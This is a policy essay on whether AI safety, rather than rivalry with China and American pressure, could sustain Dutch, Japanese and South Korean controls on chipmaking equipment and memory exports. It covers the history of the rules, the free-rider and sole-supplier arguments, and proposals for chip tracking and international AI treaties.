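# AI Safety as a Reason for Allied Chip Export Controls

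## How the allied chip controls came about

An export control bans a listed good, technology or service from leaving a country, either entirely or without a government licence. The Netherlands and Japan have such controls on the machines that make advanced computer chips. South Korea has gone less far on its own, but since the end of 2024 American rules have covered memory chips and chipmaking tools that its companies sell to China. These allied chip controls, which partly match American ones, limit who can get the hardware that runs advanced AI.

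Allied governments adopted the chip controls largely out of concern about China and under American pressure. AI safety is another possible reason to keep them. Very capable AI might help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, or might escape human control, and restricting chips might keep that danger from spreading. Whether this reason would be enough to sustain the controls if the allies no longer agreed about China depends partly on what the controls cover and how they grew.

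### Who supplies what

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a tool coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Other tools then wash away the parts softened by the light and etch the pattern into the material beneath.

Printing finer circuits requires light of a shorter wavelength. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, describes the two most important kinds of machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines print through a film of water with 193-nanometre light, and are used for chip generations from about 40 down to 7 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, for generations from 5 nanometres down. These generation sizes, or "nodes", are trade names more than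 measurements. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine in the world, and its only competitor in immersion DUV is Nikon, of Japan.

Japan's strength in chipmaking equipment extends beyond Nikon. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Japanese firms dominate in the tools that coat wafers with resist and develop it, the electron-beam machines that make the masks carrying the circuit pattern, and the equipment that shapes silicon crystals into wafers. They also excel in the very pure chemicals and materials that chip factories use up. In etching and in depositing new layers, they compete with American companies, which are the dominant or only suppliers of several types of tool.

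The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nearly every AI chip meant for a large data centre sits next to stacks of HBM, because an AI processor can work only as fast as data reaches it.

The chip supply chain depends on American technology. Chip designers rely on American design software. ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from a subsidiary in San Diego and builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. This gives the US government a legal basis for restricting their sale, even when they ship from a Dutch factory to a Chinese one.

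### Four kinds of control, and the foreign direct product rule

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* describes the four kinds of chip export controls. The case of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, helps distinguish them.

Export controls can be list-based, applying to specified items, or end-use, applying according to what the buyer will do with the item. The American rules of October 2022 used both. Eleven types of tool that are useful only for advanced chips need a licence for any buyer in China. Many other tools work for old and new chips alike, and these need a licence only if the buyer's plant makes advanced chips, which the rules defined as processors at 16 nanometres or finer, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or finer, and storage memory with 128 layers or more. SMIC's plant for 14-nanometre chips therefore lost access to both groups of tools,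 while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the general-purpose ones. An end-use control that also covers goods on no list is called a catch-all control. It requires a licence once the exporter knows, or the government tells it, that the buyer plans a forbidden use.

An end-user control applies to named customers. The American version is the Entity List, which includes Huawei and the toolmaker Naura. A services control restricts the help people can provide. American citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if none of the plant's machines are American.

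A country's export controls normally stop at its own border, but the American foreign direct product rule is an exception. It applies American export law to a product made abroad if the product is of a specified type, was made with American technology or software, and is headed to a specified country or company. The first Trump administration used it to cut Huawei off from chips made anywhere with American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, went further in the latest version, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). It presumes that every chip on the market comes from a plant with at least one American tool, so a foreign chipmaking machine with a single chip inside can count as a product of American technology. Under a companion rule, known as *de minimis*, a foreign machine normally falls under American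 law only when American parts make up more than a set share of it, and Washington can set that share at zero.

### From 2019 to the end of 2024

In 2019, the Dutch government stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China. No Chinese customer had received one before then, according to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*.

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It also added two foreign direct product rules, which applied the same limits to chips made elsewhere with American tools. The Commerce Department would review applications to sell eleven types of advanced tool to Chinese-owned plants with a "presumption of denial", in practice a ban. It would judge sales to foreign-owned plants in China case by case, and it soon gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year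 authorisations for theirs. The Netherlands and Japan had not yet joined the controls. Their companies could still sell China lithography machines that no American firm makes, and in time they might have built replacements for the American tools.

In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal. They have never published it, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed that the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to keep their companies from filling the gap that American toolmakers had left.

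Japan put its part into force first. The trade ministry issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They cover 23 types of equipment, which the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* breaks down by production step: eleven for depositing layers, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out that the controls apply regardless of destination, although much of the press described them as aimed at China. Exporters need a licence for any country, but Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, while a sale to China needs an individual permit.

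The Dutch minister announced new controls on 8 March 2023, published them in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, on 30 June and brought them into force on 1 September. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) covers DUV machines that meet two criteria it defines, as well as some deposition equipment and EUV parts.

The first test is resolution. The machine must be able to print features of 45 nanometres or less, where

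resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 comes out at about 36 nanometres and passes. A "dry" machine using the same light, with an aperture of 0.93, comes out at about 52 and stays free of the rule.

The second test is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern on one already printed. Light of 193 nanometres is too coarse to print the finest circuits in one exposure, so a factory can expose the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Each exposure adds some misalignment, and too much makes the chip fail. A DUV machine with a lower overlay figure can therefore do more of the work that a factory would otherwise want EUV for. The 2023 Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which included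 ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

Chinese factories used the months between the January deal and the start of enforcement to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Shipments continued for a while after September because the Dutch government had licensed ASML to keep delivering some of the newly controlled machines. By 1 January 2024, the government had partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

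Meanwhile the United States had restricted the older machines itself. In October 2023 it set the *de minimis* share at zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. ASML then needed an American licence to ship certain machines from the Netherlands. This lasted until 7 September 2024, when the Dutch government extended its own licence requirement to the same overlay range. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a technical change. The company would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and it expected no effect on its finances. The number of transactions is small, as the Dutch government expected about 20 licence applications a year under its own 2023 rule, and in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister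 voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) it expected the extension to add five.

| Machine | ASML models | Licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | All | Dutch; no licences for China since 2019 |
| Immersion DUV, overlay of 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | Dutch, since 1 September 2023 |
| Immersion DUV, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i, 1980i | American from October 2023, for advanced plants; Dutch since 7 September 2024 |

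On 2 December 2024 the United States issued the rules that brought South Korea into the chip controls. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), they added 140 names to the Entity List and placed new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software. They also controlled HBM for the first time, covering stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every HBM product then in production. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose bandwidth per area over total bandwidth so that nobody could avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. Because the foreign direct product rule applies, a Korean company needs an American licence to sell HBM from Korea to a Chinese chipmaker, and the Bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

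The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted 33 countries from the new requirements for chipmaking tools. Its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. Asia Business Daily explained at the time that South Korea had not adopted equipment controls at the American level. CSIS noted that the country might earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls, but it was still not on the list a year later.

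The Netherlands and Japan both widened their control lists in 2025. That November, machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less moved from the Dutch list to the European Union's common list, while those above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres stayed under national Dutch control, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). For 2026, yearly licences replaced the open-ended American waivers that Samsung and SK Hynix had held for their plants in China.

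### Where the allied rules are narrower

The Dutch and Japanese rules consist almost entirely of list-based controls. As of early 2025, no ally had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies under end-user controls as the United States has. The European Union has no end-user list for exports and has to use sanctions instead, and Japan's list covers only organisations with links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allied controls on services are also limited to weapons of mass destruction. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that, as a result, Dutch and Japanese citizens could still support advanced chip production in China, and Dutch and Japanese companies could still supply Chinese toolmakers with items that American competitors could not sell.

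Governments also differ in how they decide on licences. The United States presumes denial for most sales of advanced technology to Chinese companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that officials assess each application separately and that the measure is not an export ban. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial either.

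No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so companies may be able to avoid an ally's controls by moving production abroad. In 2019, Japan tightened licensing for several chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese suppliers responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the Japanese rule did not apply. This was legal and defeated much of the purpose of the restrictions. Makers of lithography machines might not be able to do the same, since their factories and suppliers are far harder to move than a chemical plant.

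### The rivalry rationale and the safety rationale

Two arguments can support these controls. One, the rivalry rationale, is that chips must be kept from China because it poses a military and technological challenge. American officials have stated this openly. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Fischer (2023), in *Silicon Curtain*, quotes the national security adviser Jake Sullivan on keeping "as large of a lead as possible". This concern would ease if China stopped being a rival, however dangerous AI had become.

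The safety rationale is that chips must be restricted because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whoever builds or uses it. It covers two risks. The first is misuse, where someone uses AI to do mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. This risk supports AI nonproliferation, which means keeping the tools for building or running dangerous AI from spreading to more states and groups, much as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. The second is loss of control, where an AI system might pursue ends that nobody intended and that nobody could then correct. That could happen to a well-meaning developer in a friendly country, so this risk gives no obvious reason to treat a Californian company differently from a Chinese one.

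Official documents partly mix the two rationales. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its control on HBM by citing military and intelligence uses and mass surveillance, but also the risk that AI would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and would support powerful cyberattacks. The last two are misuse concerns, although the Bureau raised them in a rule directed mainly at China. It did not list loss of control among its reasons.

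The Dutch rules name no enemy and apply the same test to every destination. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls them "country-neutral", and ASML needs a Dutch licence to send a controlled machine to Arizona as well as to Shanghai. Rules in that form could serve either AI safety or military security. However, the explanatory note to the 2023 rule justifies it by the use of advanced chips in modern weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction, and does not mention AI.

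## The case that the Chinese threat and American pressure hold the controls together

American security analysts who favour the controls have an explanation for why the Dutch government wrote about weapons and left out AI. They argue that governments give up exports when they fear a particular rival and when a protector asks them to. If that is right, even a severe danger from AI would do little to keep the controls in place.

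### What the controls cost, and why governments pay

The argument starts with money, because export controls cost allied companies Chinese sales at once, while any gain in security comes slowly. China supplied 27 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, against roughly 16 percent from the United States, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Asia Society's *Japan Must Tread Carefully in Lining Up With U.S. and Taiwan* reported that the toolmaker Tokyo Electron earned just over a quarter of its revenue from Chinese buyers around the time Japan joined the controls. South Korea sold China $46.6 billion worth of chips in 2024, more than four times what it sold the United States, according to ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025).

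On this view, governments will accept the loss if the threat is concrete enough. Gregory Allen makes the military case in CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, citing Georgetown University researchers who reviewed 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. Chinese resellers could supply the military even when American companies refused to, so Allen thinks the controls had to cover the whole country. He also cites a May 2023 warning by AI industry leaders and academics that ranked the risks of advanced AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He writes that none of those risks will be easier to manage if China becomes an "AI-enabled authoritarian superpower". This makes AI risk another reason to hold China back, but it does not support controls on a friendly country.

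Allies also accept the losses from export controls to stay on good terms with the United States, which can reward or punish their chip companies directly. In September 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran American export controls, said that Korean companies should supply HBM to the United States and its allies and not to China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. Less than three months later, the American rules on HBM left those companies little choice.

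The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would write the threat into law. It would ban the sale and servicing of important chipmaking tools for advanced Chinese plants. If allies did not align their own controls by a deadline, the Commerce Department would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defend the bill in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026). They expect it to hurt relations with allies but think this is justified, since the alliances have already survived larger shocks. They gave the deadline as 150 days. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, published after a House committee had advanced the bill, gives 240 days and recommends pairing the threat with rewards. Taiwan, for example, got better access to the American market in a trade agreement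 that obliges it to adopt the foreign direct product rule.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, 2025) compares the chip controls with the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, and helps explain why both the threat and the pressure matter. Suppliers cooperate more easily if they all feel threatened by the target and trade little with it. The embargo's members had military alliances against the Soviet Union, and the Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of their trade, yet they still quarrelled with Washington over what to sell. China is a more diffuse threat to today's allies and a much bigger customer, so Lind and Mastanduno expect the chip controls to weaken over time. China may be too diffuse a threat to hold the suppliers together, and the danger of unsafe AI, which doesn't come from any one country, looks even less likely to do so.

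### The free-rider problem

Lind and Mastanduno's reasoning can be extended to AI catastrophe, although they do not do so themselves. A catastrophe, whose likelihood is disputed, could reach countries that had restricted exports as easily as countries that had not. Each government could therefore be tempted to free ride, hoping to gain safety from other countries' restrictions without limiting its own exports.

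A rough calculation shows how large the problem could be. Suppose the Dutch government counts only harm to people in the Netherlands, who make up about 0.2 percent of humanity. It will then restrict exports on safety grounds only if

reduction in risk × harm to the Netherlands > cost to the Netherlands

If the harm would fall evenly across the world's population, humanity gains more than 400 times as much from preventing it as the Netherlands does. A restriction could therefore be worth 400 times its cost and still look like a loss to the Dutch government.

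A safety rationale could still work. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill most Dutch people would be worth a great deal of lost revenue, so a government confident that its own controls mattered might accept that loss alone. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines strengthens that case, because no other country could withhold them instead. The free-rider problem is worst when a government doubts either the danger or its own influence over it.

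Fear of China has a similar problem. Egan and Nie concede that even allies who share the concern do not want to be the first to leave the Chinese market. But Washington can deny licences or raise tariffs if an ally keeps selling, and CSIS notes that European governments may also fear losing weapons and intelligence. By contrast, nobody can withhold the benefit of averting an AI catastrophe from an ally that keeps selling. The United States could use the same pressure on behalf of AI safety, but then American pressure would be holding the controls together, whatever the allies thought about AI.

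### A different threat for each ally

The allies fear China to different degrees and for different reasons, so advocates of tighter controls stress different dangers to each.

The Netherlands faces no direct threat from China. Lind and Mastanduno attribute NATO's growing concern about China largely to its support for Russia, and CNAS has promoted an argument to the Dutch based on that support. *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (AI Policy Bulletin, 2026), which CNAS summarises on its website, cites a Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers are upgrading old ASML machines to produce 7-nanometre chips. It adds that China works with Russia on battlefield AI, so Dutch equipment can "indirectly fuel the Netherlands’ most immediate security threat".

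For this to happen, a Dutch machine has to make chips that improve Chinese AI, and China has to share the results with Russia in a form that helps Russia fight. That is plausible, but the argument would be much weaker if China stopped helping Russia. The Dutch also have a more direct complaint. OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) reports that their two intelligence services call China the "biggest threat" to the country's technological position, citing cyberattacks and the illicit transfer of knowledge by students and researchers.

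Japan has a territorial dispute with China and needs less persuading. Its cabinet called China "the greatest strategic challenge" in December 2022, and its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, soon spoke of resisting attempts to change the status quo by force in the East and South China Seas, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japanese official signals that Tokyo will join US in chip ban*. Taiwan adds an economic reason. Minoru Kihara, a former defence minister, told a seminar in Tokyo that any disruption to Taiwan's chip supply would badly hurt Japanese industry, Taiwan News reported. Just Security lists China's ability to threaten Taiwan militarily among the things that controls on chipmaking tools should limit.

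The argument about China is weaker in South Korea. Harold (2025) argues in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* that the country shares American perceptions of the threat and should help close off China's access to advanced AI inputs. Solís and Sheen give a more mixed picture in *How South Korea sees technology competition with China and export controls*. South Koreans came to view China more negatively after it punished their economy over an American missile defence system, but most still wanted friendly relations. Samsung and SK Hynix had also each invested more than $30 billion in Chinese factories.

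North Korea matters to chip controls because South Korea relies on the United States for protection against it. CFR's *Strengthening Strategic Technology Cooperation Between South Korea and the United States* credits the alliance with deterring a North Korean attack and notes that the two presidents extended it to technology in 2022. Drawing on a RAND policy game, Kang, Shlapak and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Technology Innovation, Economic Growth, and Geopolitics Policy Options for South Korea* that Seoul could not risk its relationship with Washington for Chinese economic incentives and should agree on common export controls. A country that depends on American protection has a reason to cooperate on chips whatever it thinks of China, even if the chips would never reach North Korea. That reason would remain after a thaw with Beijing, as long as Washington still asked for cooperation.

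ITIF makes a commercial argument to Seoul instead. China has put more than $150 billion of public money into chips, and its memory makers are catching up. Once they mature, they may push Korean companies out of the Chinese market, much as Chinese firms displaced foreign suppliers of solar panels. South Korea would then lose the revenue anyway, after helping its competitors.

### What would happen if relations improved

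If this position is right, the controls will loosen when the threat recedes or American pressure eases, whatever happens in AI. The threat and the pressure need not ease together. In spring 2026, according to CSIS, the White House was seeking an economic détente with China ahead of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. But relations between China and Japan had been tense since Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's comments about Taiwan the previous November (NCAFP 2026).

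A thaw between Washington and Beijing would probably affect the Netherlands before Japan, because Japan's dispute with China does not depend on the United States. In South Korea, the most important limits on HBM sales would disappear as soon as Washington withdrew its own rules. The Dutch and Japanese governments could loosen their controls without changing the rules, by approving more export applications. A government that mainly feared an AI catastrophe would have no reason to loosen its controls after a thaw, and might even become stricter with friendly buyers.

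Mixed signals from Washington have already made the controls look less permanent. Egan and Nie write that allies see an executive branch willing to do business with China and a Congress that wants tighter restrictions, and have started to see the controls as negotiable. Allies also resent giving up Chinese revenue while American companies still sell some AI chips in China. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, also thinks disputes within the Trump administration over Nvidia's sales to China have made the American effort less credible.

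American demands can also conflict. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that Washington is threatening the two Korean companies with higher tariffs unless they make more chips in the United States. But SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm has dropped plans for two plants in New York after struggling to get American approval to ship equipment to its factory in China. Allies have less reason to cooperate for the sake of American favour if cooperating does not reliably earn it.

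### Retaliation, and how long the rivalry has to last

The main objection to justifying the controls by the Chinese threat is that the justification disappears if the rivalry eases, and China can retaliate in the meantime. In 2010 it retaliated for a clash in the East China Sea by suspending rare earth exports to Japan, a precedent that Fortune (2024) recalled when American officials were pressing Japan for further chip controls. According to Hsiao's *Beijing's dual-use controls test Japan's economic security strategy*, China tightened controls in January 2026 on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses.

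The Dutch had their own warning in 2025. Their government took control of Nexperia, a maker of basic chips, partly because of American pressure, and in October China restricted exports of the company's chips. CSIS links the resulting shortages to shutdowns at Honda plants in Mexico, and Lawfare reports that European carmakers found no workaround until January 2026. In April 2026, China issued regulations that let it bar companies operating there from complying with foreign rules it considers unjustified. Just Security warns that ASML could face conflicting legal obligations in the United States and China.

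A safety rationale might not have protected the allies from this. The Dutch and Japanese chip rules already avoid naming China, and Lind and Mastanduno quote a report that Japan left China out for fear of angering a major trading partner. Chinese factories lose access to the same machines whatever reason a government gives. A neutral rationale would probably help only if China believed it, and China could more easily believe it if the controls also hurt someone besides China.

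Some supporters of the controls would instead help allies bear the costs. The Hoover Institution's *US Allies, Partners, and Friends* warns that allies will not sustain controls that are "just an ongoing cost" to their companies, and proposes more trade among partners to make up for some of the lost business. Egan and Nie want Washington to further restrict American chip sales to China so that American companies share the burden.

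Even if the rivalry with China ends, the controls may have stopped being useful by then. They need a reason only while denying China chips and machines makes a difference, and that may not be very long. Egan and Nie describe a "narrow window" in which the United States and its allies can secure their lead in chipmaking equipment. Domestic lithography machines meet only about 1 percent of China's needs, according to CSIS, but the Chinese government now wants its factories to buy at least half of their equipment at home. Lind and Mastanduno expect that the rivalry could continue for decades.

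However, policy can waver even during a long rivalry. Lind and Mastanduno think controls work best at the beginning, before the target adapts, and that the coalition behind them then weakens even if the rivalry continues. A two-year détente could also take up much of the window if the window is only a few years long, and the machines that ASML and Tokyo Electron shipped to China during it would go on making chips long after relations had worsened again.

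## The case that preventing AI catastrophe could hold them together

People who worry mainly about AI would consider selling a chipmaking machine just as risky if relations with Beijing improved. Several proposals base export controls on this view, but they disagree about who should be denied chips, and some would loosen some existing allied controls.

### Treating chips like uranium

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They compare AI chips with the material for nuclear bombs. They expect the great powers to deter each other from racing to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. Countries would still compete in other ways, but would cooperate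 to keep chips and dangerous models from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to produce, so governments can limit the spread of bombs by controlling the material. Advanced chips are also hard to produce, and very few companies have mastered the process. More computing power makes a more capable model, much as more uranium can make a bigger explosion. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used on a model and its performance on standard tests. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms, because they are physical objects, while anyone can copy an algorithm over the internet.

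Under the proposal, governments would know where every high-end chip is. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres, and inspectors would confirm that dead chips had been disposed of so that nobody could secretly resell them. A chip could also use the time signals take to reach it from known points to calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. It could then switch itself off if it was in the wrong country.

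Something similar already exists for EUV machines. In 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of the machines might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*).

Even enemies might cooperate on tracking chips, because no government gains from a terrorist with an engineered pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. They think China would guard its own chips for the same reason. This shared interest would outlast the rivalry, and governments could probably act on it more easily without the rivalry. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore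 that reroutes chips to China, and China is not a rogue actor by their definition, so the plan is still partly motivated by rivalry.

The larger difficulty is that the Dutch and Japanese controls apply to chipmaking machines, which no terrorist group is going to buy. Terrorists may not need many chips either. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train but only a few to run. A group that stole or downloaded the finished model would need only those few. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want companies to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The threat from terrorists is a better reason for that than for restricting ASML's machine sales.

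Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. He gives a more direct reason to control chipmaking tools. A handful of plants make nearly all high-end AI chips, so a government that wanted to track new chips would know where to look. Each additional country with such plants would make tracking harder. He therefore recommends that governments, at a minimum, limit exports of chipmaking tools to countries likely to accept inspections in future.

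To accept this argument, a government only has to think that it might want to restrain AI later, and that by then there could be too many untracked chips to find. It doesn't have to believe that AI is already dangerous. Barnett stresses that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so waiting for a clear signal may mean waiting too long. An ally that is undecided about AI risk would probably find this more persuasive than a prediction of catastrophe. Barnett describes the present cost of his policies as relatively small. That may be true for the world, but it is harder to say of ASML if China is one of the countries that fail the test.

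### An "NPT for AI"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars its members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not accept the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement on the same pattern in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international AI agency would set safety standards for the most powerful models and check that countries enforced them. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that passed these checks.

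Belfield would build this out of the existing export controls, in four steps:

1. Give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies.
2. Keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and audit it at random.
3. Require security features on the chips themselves, such as location checks.
4. Withhold chips from countries that do not follow the agency's standards.

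The early steps would also help enforce today's controls on China, so governments could take them without agreeing about AI safety. Only the last step requires a safety rationale. That makes the plan easier to start, but governments could stop after the third step and end up with only better enforcement of the current controls.

Belfield accepts that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan currently cooperate because of China and their alliances with Washington. He expects them to have another reason once they regulate frontier AI at home. They would not want their exporters to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax regulation. An unsafe model built there could harm them, and their own companies would lose business to less regulated competitors.

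This gives governments a commercial reason for restraint, which most safety arguments lack. That reason is weaker for a country like the Netherlands, whose main stake in AI is selling machines to other countries' chip plants, because a haven would be another customer.

Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. However, China could regain access to chips by meeting the standards, an option the current controls do not offer. If China met them, the agreement would not require anyone to keep refusing it chips.

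### A coalition that includes China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty that would include China from the start. They also work at MIRI, and think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general AI, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems.

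The coalition has to include both the United States and China because superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Abecassis compares the coalition to defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

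The draft has different trade rules for chips and for the equipment that makes them:

| Sale | To a member | To a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval by default, with tracking | Refusal by default |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Refusal by default |

Equipment gets the stricter rule because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for much longer. A country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave. To discourage this, a departing member would have to give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

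Under these terms, China would be a member and could buy AI chips that it cannot buy today, so the American limits on Korean HBM would lose much of their purpose. Controls on lithography machines would survive, but the Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so ASML would need China's consent to send a machine to Arizona. South Korea could not leave the agreement without giving up the equipment that its largest exporters depend on.

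The draft leaves room on the council for other states with particular leverage over AI, and the Netherlands would have an obvious claim to a seat. Without one, it would exchange American pressure for joint American and Chinese control. A government would have to take the risk of extinction very seriously to accept that. Scher and his co-authors concede that the political will does not exist yet.

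### Whether middle powers could go first

Another proposal is for middle powers to form the coalition themselves. In one design, an agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to outsiders and jointly raise the penalties until the superpowers preferred to join. Middle powers have a motive, since they would suffer in a catastrophe they can do little to prevent alone. But Washington could pressure each of them separately, and the early members would be the most exposed.

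Forethought, a research group, has published a competing plan in which middle powers bargain for access to frontier AI. A government that followed this plan would use its place in the supply chain to share in AI progress, and would have little reason to slow that progress. Access would also bring benefits sooner than restraint, which is beneficial only if enough other countries join in.

Campaigners have asked the Dutch to act alone. At a protest of about 25 people in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025, PauseAI (2025) demanded that ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept independent checks and require the same of their own business customers. The group argued that there is no quick way to superintelligence without ASML because no other company makes EUV machines.

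### The sole-supplier argument

PauseAI's reasoning leads to the best argument that allies would keep their controls for the sake of safety. A government usually has an excuse for selling something dangerous, which is that the buyer will get it elsewhere. How good the excuse is depends on the other suppliers:

effect of refusing = effect of a complete cut-off × (1 − share of the supply that others would replace)

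A supplier's refusal to sell achieves a tenth of what a complete cut-off would if rivals would replace 90 percent of the lost supply, and all of it if they would replace none. A sole supplier also cannot rely on others to hold back, because their restraint cannot make up for its sales. The free-rider problem would remain, but the Dutch could no longer tell themselves that their decision makes no difference.

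This argument fits AI chips better than nuclear technology because chip production depends on fewer manufacturers. Belfield reports that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting countries, covers items with both civilian and military uses that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three.

**EUV machines** are the clearest case. Dylan discusses the main alternative, nanoimprint, which stamps the circuit pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. Canon has invested in it for years, but the stamps wear out, and analysts do not expect it to replace EUV for the most advanced chips soon. ORF America's *Beyond ASML* proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India cooperate on a competing EUV machine. Using ASML's monopoly for political ends would give them more reason to try.

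Two companies supply immersion DUV machines, ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan. If only the Netherlands refused to sell them, Nikon could take some of the orders, depending on how fast it could expand. If Japan was also refusing, a Dutch sale would undo both countries' efforts. Each government therefore has a good reason to keep refusing while the other does, and much less reason once the other starts selling. This is a problem of trust more than of free riding, since neither can sell and still benefit from a cut-off.

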